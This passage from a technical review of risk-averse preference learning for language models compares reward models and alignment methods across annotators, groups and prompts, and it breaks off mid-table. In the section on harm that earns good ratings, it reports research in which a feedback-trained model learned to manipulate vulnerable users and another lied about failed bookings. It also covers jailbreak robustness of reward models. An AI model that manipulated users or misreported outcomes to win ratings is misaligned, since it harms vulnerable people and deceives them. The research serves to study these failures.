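The written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a practical answer about corporate norms, and two also accepted one about language and national identity. Even a factual question can have two good answers. Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

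With only 20 people, the study is too small to estimate how common this is in Malaysia, let alone elsewhere. But it suggests that developers could easily improve data collection by asking whether the losing response would have been acceptable. They could then apply annotator risk to the share of people who find a response unacceptable, and ignore mild preferences between two good answers.

### Values, ambiguity and error

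*PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harm, cites earlier work that traces disagreement to unclear tasks, context and differences between annotators. Separating differing values, ambiguity and error helps when dealing with annotator risk, because each needs different treatment.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some annotators mistakenly rated the whole conversation instead of only the final response, an error that calls for clearer instructions or corrected labels. Others marked a response unsafe because it changed the subject without refusing or rebutting the user. If the instructions don't say whether changing the subject is acceptable, the task is ambiguous, and the developer has to decide. If the *prompt* is ambiguous,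 the model can ask what the user meant or cover both readings.

A risk measure applied to annotators should give extra weight to disagreement that comes from differing values, where people understand the question, read the answer correctly and still want different things. Giving extra weight to disagreement from people who misunderstood the question or misread the answer would train the model on their misunderstandings.

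Annotators' errors can look like differences in values in the data. Asking annotators the same question again can expose those who are wavering or careless, but someone who misreads the task will misread it every time, so their votes will be as consistent as those of a person with a firm moral view. Asking for reasons would catch some of these errors, as would a few test items with an answer that only someone who misread the instructions would choose.

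### Harm that earns good ratings

So far, "badly served" has meant that someone dislikes a response. Some of the worst harm falls on people who like what they get.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs, and a few "gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their messages and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and toxicity did not change.

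The simulation shows that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm and tested no real users.

Horwitz and colleagues cite this study as a reason for making preference learning sensitive to risk. But applying a risk measure to the users' own ratings could make the problem worse. Suppose 98% of users rate their answers at 0.7 on average, while the other 2% rate honest advice at 0.6 and harmful encouragement at 0.95. Switching those 2% to harmful encouragement raises the overall average by 0.007. It raises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.02$ from 0.6 to 0.7, a gain about 14 times as large, because CVaR gives the most weight to the least satisfied users, and in this example harmful encouragement satisfies them more than honest advice does.

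Someone other than the user therefore has to score the outcome. If an outside judge gives harmful answers 0 and all others 1, the manipulative policy averages 0.98, but its CVaR at 0.02 is 0. An outside judge doesn't fully solve the problem, though. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

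Evidence from real conversations supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

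In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share of thumbs up was higher than usual when there was moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm, or for users to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. Some users later regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them. But most of those who acted on a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to complain.

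These data are observational, and people who click a rating button may not be typical. The study also cannot show whether the chatbot made anyone's beliefs worse than they would otherwise have been. It does give a rough estimate of the problem's size. The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Grouping prompts by topic would find many of the risky conversations without identifying vulnerable users.

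### Annotators are not users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of a crisis or of unusual emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users above 900 million. The table combines these figures and also gives the number of such users that a random sample the size of PRISM would contain.

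| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Among 900 million users | Among 1,500 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 1 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 2 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 2 |

The head counts are rough because the shares are a few months older than the user total and some people appear in more than one row. Rare conditions are also hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would turn a true share of 0.15% into 0.25%. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises, since some people in any population this large will be in crisis every week.

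Still, a tail over annotators can miss the users most at risk, as the last column shows. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ over 1,500 annotators averages the worst-served 375 people. Even if both people with suicidal intent were among them, they would make up only about 0.5% of that tail. A random pool would need about 20,000 people to include 30 with suicidal intent, and probably more, because people in crisis may be less likely to sign up for paid rating work.

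Choosing annotators who better match the target population would help account for differing values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, recommends this, along with publishing annotators' individual votes. But matching annotators on age, gender and ethnicity won't reproduce a temporary state such as being in crisis. Annotators also usually judge other people's conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person as it can to a user.

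Prompts from people seeking emotional support are much easier to find than annotators in crisis. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for mental health support, including almost half of those in severe distress. A developer worried about these users can therefore treat such prompts as a separate stratum, apply prompt risk or response risk to them, and have clinicians judge the answers.

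OpenAI tests its models in a similar way, on difficult conversations that are likely to draw out bad responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from a new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even for these conversations a developer needs several expert judgements per response to decide which ones belong in the tail.

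## Experiments with risk over annotators and groups

Small groups of annotators are hard to recruit, so most experiments on annotator risk use groups that researchers can create or label themselves. Some use two sets of labelling instructions, and others use countries, scoring criteria or simulated users.

### Ranking responses by a low quantile

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether distributional preference learning could make a reward model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators picked the more helpful response for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. A reward model trained on both halves is not given the instruction as input, so the instruction is hidden context.

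Most prompts in the harmlessness half were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could at first guess from the prompt which instruction applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotator 63% of the time when both followed the same instruction.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model in three forms. The standard form gives each response one score. The second predicts a normal distribution of utility with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The third assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1. Its loss is the negative log of the probability that a random draw from the preferred response's distribution exceeds a random draw from the other response's, with ties counting half.

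The cautious versions rank responses by their 0.01 quantile, the value that utility falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, this is $r - 2.33s$, which gives the same ranking as CVaR at $\alpha \approx 0.026$. Suppose a jailbroken answer is helpful but harmful, so its utility has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The jailbroken answer's quantile is −1.33 and the refusal's is −0.20, so the cautious versions rank the refusal higher despite its lower mean.

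The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, each with one safe response and one harmful response from ChatGPT or Claude. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which the reward model's ranking matches the human vote on which response is more helpful.

| Reward model | Training votes | Ranks by | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
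|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten utilities | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten utilities | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by the mean instead of the quantile, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. This is probably because a wide spread pulls a response's predicted win rates towards one half, so the model can fit a harmful response's many losses without lowering its mean. In the normal version, using the quantile corrected a net 19 pairs compared with ranking by the mean, but only 9 compared with the standard model, because part of the gain only offset the mean's worse performance.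 The version with ten utilities had a clearer advantage of 22 pairs over the standard model.

The predicted spread did reflect the mixture of instructions. In the normal version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variance in utility on helpfulness votes alone and 77% on harmlessness votes alone, but only 53% on the combined data.

At the 0.01 level, the experiment is close to applying a worst-case rule over two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. If two instructions are equally common and each gives a response one utility, the true distribution has only two values, so the 0.01 quantile, like every quantile below one half, is the lower value. The experiment tests whether a reward model can find the two objectives without labels, but it provides little evidence about small groups of people.

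Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested only how reward models rank existing responses, and did not train a chatbot on the cautious score. Such training would favor responses whose spread the reward model underestimates, and a test on a fixed set of 187 pairs cannot detect this effect.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues did train policies, using a method called MaxMin-RLHF that first sorts users into a chosen number of groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each user to the model that makes that user's votes most probable, and refits each model on its users' votes. It repeats the assignment and refitting until the models converge. To train the policy, the algorithm repeatedly calculates each group's average reward and takes a reinforcement-learning step to raise the lowest one.

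Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would not change how well the model fits the votes, but it could change which group looks worst off. Measuring each group's win rate against the same opponent would avoid this problem.

In a small experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for two artificial groups. An 80% majority wanted positive reviews and a 20% minority wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

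A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from three pairs of groups with different written preferences. The researchers first varied the groups' relative sizes and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's votes in the first pair. With equal groups, accuracy was 67% for one and 70% for the other. When the first group was twice as large as the second, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, no better than guessing, and when it was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42%.

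They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare them with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, according to each group's preferences. The table shows win rates averaged over the three pairs of groups.

| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, groups 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, groups 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
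| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 model by about 12 points for the smaller group, with no loss for the larger group. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on votes from users split evenly between the groups, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 model, which it beats by about 4 points. That difference could be chance, because each average comes from only 150 comparisons and has a standard error of about 4 points.

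If the two groups disagreed about every comparison, their win rates against the original model would add up to 100%. For MaxMin-RLHF they add up to 114%, so part of the improvement must come from qualities that both groups like. The clustering was also easier than it would be with real annotators, who do not vote according to a single written instruction. The algorithm was given the correct number of groups, and after four rounds it had placed every simulated user correctly.

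When developers already know each person's group, they can skip the clustering. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea directly to the DPO or IPO loss. (The method's acronym, GRPO, more often refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) At each step their algorithm draws a comparison from some group $g$ and updates that group's weight:

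$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\Big(\eta\, \frac{N}{N_g} \times \text{loss}\Big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons in the data, $N_g$ is the number from group $g$, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to 1, then multiplies the policy's training step by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for drawing small groups less often. A group's weight depends on all its past losses, so a group that stays hard to fit keeps gaining influence, even when it is hard to fit because its members disagree with each other.

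As in the earlier three-response example, minimising the worst group's loss can leave a policy stuck at its starting point when the policy cannot distinguish the groups. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently and the groups' preferences no longer conflict. They prove that, with such prompts, the worst-group objective has the same ideal policy as the ordinary one. In effect, the groups become categories of prompts, and reweighting them is not a way to find a compromise between groups.

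Their main experiment used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country and asked for its people's opinion on a question. The most popular answer in that country counted as the winner, and another answer, chosen at random, was the loser. Over five runs with the small model Gemma-2B, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-served country, and the gap between countries narrowed. The algorithm gave the most weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly before preference training.

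This experiment uses real opinions, but it measures how well a model predicts a country's most popular answer, not how well the model serves people there. It also ignores minority opinions within each country, since a top answer with 40% support counts the same as one with 95%.

In simulations with two groups, Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler method did almost as well. Their method had a larger advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some of these tests, however, robust IPO lowered the worst group's loss but chose actions with lower true rewards than ordinary IPO did, so lowering a group's loss did not always improve its outcomes.

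### Keeping several policies

MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy for everyone, and group robust preference optimisation trains one policy that takes a group label as input. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, instead keep a set of policies or reward models and leave the choice between them for later. They want the set to contain a good match for each group, without using labels for group membership.

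They search for the set using lexicase selection. The algorithm starts with many random candidates and puts the recorded votes in random order. It keeps only the candidates that agree with the first vote, then drops those that disagree with the second, and so on, skipping any vote that no remaining candidate agrees with. It stops when one candidate is left or the votes run out. The algorithm repeats this with new random orders to fill the next generation of candidates, makes small random changes to them, and starts again. When two votes conflict, the earlier one decides, so different orders favour different groups.

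In a simple grid world, half the simulated annotators wanted an agent to reach its goal through the top door and half through the bottom one. The method found a policy for each door, while the comparison method found only one policy. The method also found better policies than the comparison methods in simulated robot tasks where one group wanted speed and the other wanted slow, safe movements.

The researchers prove that, without noise, every group's ideal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy agrees with all the same votes and at least one more. But a Pareto-optimal policy need not be any group's ideal. In the three-response example, the two groups disagree about every pair, so any strict ranking of A, B and C agrees with exactly half of the six possible votes. All six rankings are therefore Pareto-optimal, although people hold only two of them. A set learned from anonymous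 votes can include the four rankings that nobody holds, and the algorithm cannot identify them.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also repeated the jailbreak test with a set of reward models, made by keeping most of a trained Llama-2 reward model fixed and searching over its last layer. Averaging the set's scores gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6%. Ranking by the 10th percentile across the set reduced it to 15.0%, with 65.7% helpfulness accuracy. The best distributional version, at 13.4%, did better by only three pairs out of 187. In distributional preference learning, the cautious quantile accounted for all of the improvement over the standard model, whereas here the plain average achieved most of it and using the 10th percentile corrected only five more pairs.

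Keeping a set of reward models works best when each person can have their own answer. In the three-response example, the majority could get A and the minority B, and nobody would have to settle for C. In a toy version of the problem, votes equal to 2% of the training data were enough to pick the right reward model for each group. But personal choice doesn't prevent jailbreaks, since a person seeking harmful help would pick the reward model that scores only helpfulness. It also can't help when many people have to share one answer.

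### Caution when choosing a finished response

A developer can also apply annotator risk to a model's responses without changing the model. *DARC* (2026) samples several candidate responses to a prompt, collects ratings for each, and picks the one with the highest entropic value across raters. A second version excludes candidates whose entropic value is too far below their average rating. A third takes all candidates whose entropic value is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best and picks the one whose ratings vary least.

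The human evaluation used prompts from MT-Bench, a standard chatbot benchmark. The researchers split the raters into two sets, one for choosing responses and the other for judging the choices. The baseline picked the candidate with the highest estimated average rating.

| Rule | Average rating | Standard deviation between raters | Average on the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated average | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
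| Highest entropic value | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| Entropic value, with a cap on the gap | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| Entropic value, then least disagreement | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

The gains were larger where people disagreed more. On the most contested fifth of prompts, the third version beat the baseline 51% of the time and lost 4% of the time. On the least contested fifth, it won 11% of the time, lost 9%, and tied on the rest.

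The higher average rating is surprising because the baseline is meant to maximise it, and no other rule could do better if the baseline's estimates were accurate. The cautious rules must therefore have avoided some responses whose averages the baseline overestimated. Part of their advantage is protection against bad estimates, which would be useful even if all raters had the same tastes. When the researchers used a reward model both to choose and to score the responses, the result was closer to what theory predicts. With Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, the third version had a slightly lower average reward, 4.46 against 4.53, and a lower measured risk.

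The last column of the table averages over prompts, so it does not show how the least satisfied raters fared. The falling standard deviation is better evidence, although it would also fall if the most enthusiastic raters became less enthusiastic. But the average also rose, so the least satisfied raters probably did benefit.

Collecting several human ratings for each candidate is far too slow for a live chatbot, so in ordinary use the method rewrites each response several times, scores the rewrites with a reward model, and uses the variation in their scores to estimate human disagreement. With 8 to 16 rewrites, this adds about 2% to 3% to the response time. The rank correlation between this variation and actual disagreement was 0.65, falling to 0.41 after the researchers controlled for average reward and length. Of the fifth of prompts the method flagged as most contested, 64% were also in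 the fifth on which people disagreed most. That is accurate enough to choose which prompts to send for human ratings, but it would miss about a third of the contested ones.

### When the annotators are criteria

The same mathematics applies when the "annotators" are different criteria for a good answer. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, train models on several reward signals at once. For each prompt the model writes $G$ responses, and each response gets a score on each of $M$ criteria. The algorithm first rescales every criterion to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the $G$ responses. It then combines a response's rescaled scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ with a soft minimum:

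$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\Big).$$

This is entropic risk with $\tau = k$ and equal probability on every criterion, so a larger $k$ is more cautious.

Averaging lets a strong score on one criterion hide a failure on another. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions with detailed marking criteria, 7-billion-parameter models trained on the average scored 43% for communication quality but only 12% for completeness.

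Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on medical questions that each had 5 to 17 criteria. They ran each method five times for 300 steps, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 during training. The table gives the average HealthBench scores for the 14-billion-parameter models.

| How the criteria enter training | Best checkpoint | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of rescaled scores | 0.207 | 0.042 |
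| Weighted sum of raw scores | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Lowest rescaled score | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum scored 0.254, clearly better than the 0.207 for the average of rescaled scores. But asking the judge for one overall score gave 0.242 with no risk measure, and the soft minimum's lead over that is small compared with the variation between training runs. At 7 billion parameters, the weighted sum and the soft minimum were almost equal, at 0.213 and 0.214. The last column shows a stronger result for the soft minimum. Most methods got much worse if training went on too long, and at 14 billion parameters the soft minimum lost the least. This matters in practice because a developer may not have a good benchmark for choosing when to stop.

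In the single runs that the researchers broke down by category, the soft minimum improved accuracy, completeness and awareness of context compared with averaging, but lost some communication quality and instruction following. On a second task, calling software tools correctly, models trained with the soft minimum learned the required format more reliably but ended with about the same accuracy as those trained with averaging.

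The rescaling determines which failures count as "worst". Suppose 15 of 16 responses meet one criterion and only one meets another. The response that fails the first criterion gets a rescaled score of −3.9 on it, while the 15 that fail the second get −0.26. At $k = 2$, if a response fails both, its first failure gets over a thousand times the weight of its second. A criterion that every response fails has no effect on training. The soft minimum therefore penalizes a response most for failing where the other responses succeed, even if the model fails other criteria more often. Rescaling also erases the importance weights, so an optional yes-or-no criterion counts as much as an essential one. When the researchers restored those weights after rescaling, the soft minimum did worse in single runs.

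Using criteria avoids one of the hardest problems with human annotators, which is working out from a few votes who disagrees with whom, because every response gets a score on every criterion. But criteria have no natural population shares as groups of people do, so a criterion's share depends on how someone wrote the list. Splitting "the answer is clear" into three criteria triples its weight under an average or a soft minimum. The usual objection to caution, that it gives a small group a veto, also has less force when the "group" is harmlessness, since a developer may well want a seriously harmful answer to lose however helpful it is.

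### A bias that every judge shares

Most of these experiments use AI models as annotators or judges, and risk aversion over annotators or groups cannot remove a bias that all of these models share. GPT-3.5 relabelled half the jailbreak data, GPT-4 simulated the users in MaxMin-RLHF and judged the results, and GPT-4o-mini graded every training criterion for Montero and colleagues.

If every judge overrates a response by $b$, its combined score also rises by $b$, however cautious the risk measure, because the measure penalizes differences between judges and a shared bias doesn't change those differences.

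Biases that only some judges have are different from biases that all judges share. Suppose a short answer deserves 0.6 and a long one 0.5, and three unbiased judges would give those scores.

| Bias | Average picks | Worst case picks |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges add 0.2 to the long answer | Long (0.70 to 0.60) | Long (0.70 to 0.60) |
| Two judges add 0.2 to the long answer | Long (0.63 to 0.60) | Short (0.60 to 0.50) |
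| One judge takes 0.2 off the short answer | Short (0.53 to 0.50) | Long (0.50 to 0.40) |

Using the lowest score across judges corrects the second bias, since one honest judge is enough to bring down an overrated answer's score, but it worsens the third because one unfair judge can do the same to a good answer. Caution across judges therefore makes most sense when overrating is the main danger, as with a harmful response that looks helpful.

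Montero and colleagues tested a related problem by replacing the scores on one criterion with random ones. Taking the lowest score gave this criterion 2.1 times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, while the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. Moderate caution thus limits the damage from random errors. But these errors were independent from one response to the next, so the test does not cover a judge with a consistent bias towards one kind of answer. If one model scores every criterion, a bias towards long answers could raise many of the scores at once.

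The rewriting method in *DARC* has the same weakness. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, a rewrite of similar length also scores higher, so the scores vary little and the response looks uncontroversial. *DARC* therefore also tests rewrites that even out length, formatting and flattering or apologetic phrases. These can reveal a bias that someone has thought to look for. Another version combines three reward models with a soft minimum, and it usually beat the baseline. But the same three models scored the results, so the test could not detect a bias they shared. Finding an unexpected shared bias requires evidence from outside those models, such as human ratings or answers that someone can check.

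### Who defined the groups, and what the others lost

| Study | Groups | Who or what judged the result | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Two labelling instructions | Fixed safe and harmful pairs; human helpfulness votes | Helpfulness accuracy about 2 points lower |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Clusters of simulated users | GPT-4 | No visible loss |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Countries | Survey answers | Smaller gap between countries |
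| Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues | None given | The same jailbreak and helpfulness tests | Helpfulness accuracy 2 to 2.5 points lower |
| *DARC* | Individual raters | Separate human raters | Average rating 0.3 to 0.5 higher |
| Montero and colleagues | Marking criteria | HealthBench criteria | Some loss of communication quality |

The majority lost very little in these experiments, but in the theoretical example with 60% and 40% groups, moving from A to the compromise C lowered the majority's win rate by a third. The difference probably arises because the experiments' test cases required little compromise. A film review can be both positive and short, and a reward model can give harmful answers low scores without changing its scores for harmless ones. A model that can identify which country a question concerns does not have to compromise between countries. None of these studies tested two groups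 of real people who want incompatible things and must share one answer. Annotator risk should matter most in that case, and the majority should also lose the most.

Only the *DARC* experiment collected new ratings from people, and it selected among finished responses without training a policy. A direct test would recruit a larger and a smaller group that disagree on a set of prompts, train a policy on both groups' votes at each of several levels of caution, and ask other members of both groups to rate the answers. The ratings would show how much each level helps the smaller group and hurts the larger one, which a developer needs to know before choosing $\alpha$ or $\tau$.

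## Experiments with risk over prompts and preference data

A risk measure over training examples needs no annotator identities or group labels. Several methods use distributionally robust optimisation, in which an adversary chooses a distribution within radius $\rho$ of the training data. These methods work with losses, so higher values are worse.

### How a set turns into weights

At each training step, the algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) draws a batch of recorded comparisons and calculates the loss on each. It then finds the weights, within distance $\rho$ of equal weights, that maximize the batch's weighted loss. Finally, it multiplies each comparison's gradient by its weight and updates the model.

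They measure distance by total variation, which is the share of weight that moves from some examples to others. The worst weights take $\rho$ from the examples with the lowest losses and give all of it to the single worst example. The weighted loss is therefore

$$\rho \max_i \ell_i + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell),$$

where CVaR averages the highest-loss $1-\rho$ share of the batch. So total variation gives a mixture of CVaR and the worst case, and the worst-case part matters a lot. In a batch of 64 with $\rho = 0.2$, the worst example gets about 22% of the weight instead of 1.6%. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ on its own would raise it only to 2%.

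*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) builds one version of DPO on a KL set, weighting each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature. If the weights stay fixed while the gradient is calculated, this is entropic risk with $\tau = 1/T$. A fixed KL radius would require $T$ to change as the losses change, but the algorithm keeps $T$ constant.

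| Set | Weights on losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 2.0 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.80 |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.25$ | 0%, 25%, 25%, 50% | 1.25 |
| KL, $T = 1$ | 10%, 13%, 15%, 62% | 1.40 |

Xu and colleagues used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.005, an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 485 million times as much weight. Training at that temperature therefore uses little except the highest-loss example in each batch, unless the losses are almost equal.

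Both kinds of set only reweight recorded examples, so they can't add prompts missing from the data. A Wasserstein set also lets examples move. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares the Wasserstein distance to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another, which depends on how much sand moves and how far. The adversary can therefore shift a recorded prompt to a slightly different wording on which the model does worse. The worst-case loss then depends on losses at points outside the data, so it doesn't correspond to any risk measure over the recorded losses alone.

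Searching all nearby examples would be too expensive, so the Wasserstein version of DPO from Xu and colleagues adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \|\nabla_{z}\,\ell(z_i)\|^2}.$$

The gradient is with respect to the example $z_i$, not the model's parameters. It measures how quickly the loss would change if the example changed a little, so the penalty favours models whose loss is flat around the data. Using it on text still requires a definition of distance between texts, which *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns may not match what people consider similar.

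### What the adversary may change

Mandal and colleagues present their method as protection against a change in prompts. This describes the last stage of their RLHF pipeline, where the adversary reweights prompts according to the reward minus the KL penalty. The algorithm estimates each prompt's difficulty from one sampled response, however, so an unusually poor response can make an easy prompt look hard. In their reward-model and DPO training, the adversary reweights whole comparisons, including the recorded preference. If seven people prefer one response and three prefer the other, the adversary can turn the 7–3 split into 5–5, whereas reweighting prompts alone would leave it unchanged.

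Xu and colleagues put the uncertainty set around the whole dataset to protect against changes in preferences. Their KL version allows the same kind of changes to the data as the robust DPO of Mandal and colleagues, although the two papers describe different threats. Neither method can add a preference label that no annotator gave.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that such sets are too broad, because the adversary can put weight on prompts and responses that are very unlikely in practice. They keep the prompts and responses fixed and let only the vote share $q$ on each pair change, by at most $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. With $\rho = 0.04$, a model that favours the majority's choice trains as if that choice had received 50% of the votes instead of 60%, or 91% instead of 95%. This discourages confidence on contested pairs. But if each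 pair has a single vote, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the allowed change is zero and the method reduces to ordinary DPO unless the developer first softens the labels.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) makes a different algorithm, REBEL, robust. REBEL samples two new responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, and trains the policy so that the change in their log-odds matches the difference in reward. Its loss is a squared error, as in IPO. The robust version puts a KL, Wasserstein or chi-squared set around the new pairs and their reward differences, so its adversary can exploit errors in the reward model.

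The chi-squared set ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold $u$ and weights the others by how far they exceed it. For a set of radius $\varepsilon$, the threshold should minimise

$$u + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \max(\ell_i - u,\,0)^2}.$$

Sahu and Wells print $2\varepsilon$ instead of $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the expression with $2\varepsilon$ keeps decreasing as $u$ decreases, so it has no minimum.

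*Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the policy and an adversary play a Stackelberg game, meaning that the policy moves first and the adversary responds. The adversary changes only one number per pair, the gap between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards, and picks the worst distribution of these gaps within a Wasserstein set.

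This set does not change which policy is trained if the gaps can take any value and the problem is solved exactly. The DPO loss rises by at most 1 when a gap falls by 1, so moving the gaps by $\rho$ on average raises the average loss by at most $\rho$. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a tiny share of the pairs a very long way. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus $\rho$ for every policy, and both losses are minimized by the same policy. Any benefit must come from the approximate solver, which replaces the loss with the maximum of several straight lines. The paper calls this maximum concave because the theorem it uses requires a concave loss, but a maximum of straight lines is convex.

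Two methods divide the adversary's powers more finely. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) reweights segments within a response so that difficult steps in a solution count for more. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) gives the adversary separate budgets for changing the mix of groups, moving each prompt's numerical representation, and flipping labels.

| Method | What the adversary may change |
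|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The vote share on each pair |
| Chu and colleagues | The reward gap of each pair |
| Mandal and colleagues, policy stage | How much each prompt counts |
| Mandal and colleagues, reward model and DPO | How much each comparison counts |
| Xu and colleagues, KL version | How much each comparison counts |
| Sahu and Wells | How much each newly sampled pair counts or, with a Wasserstein set, its content |
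| Jian and Yang | Group shares, prompts and labels, each within its own limit |
| Xu and colleagues, Wasserstein version | Any part of a comparison |

### Results on new data

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a public collection, and tested it on other datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model or the DPO policy picked the preferred response.

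| Test | Ordinary | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
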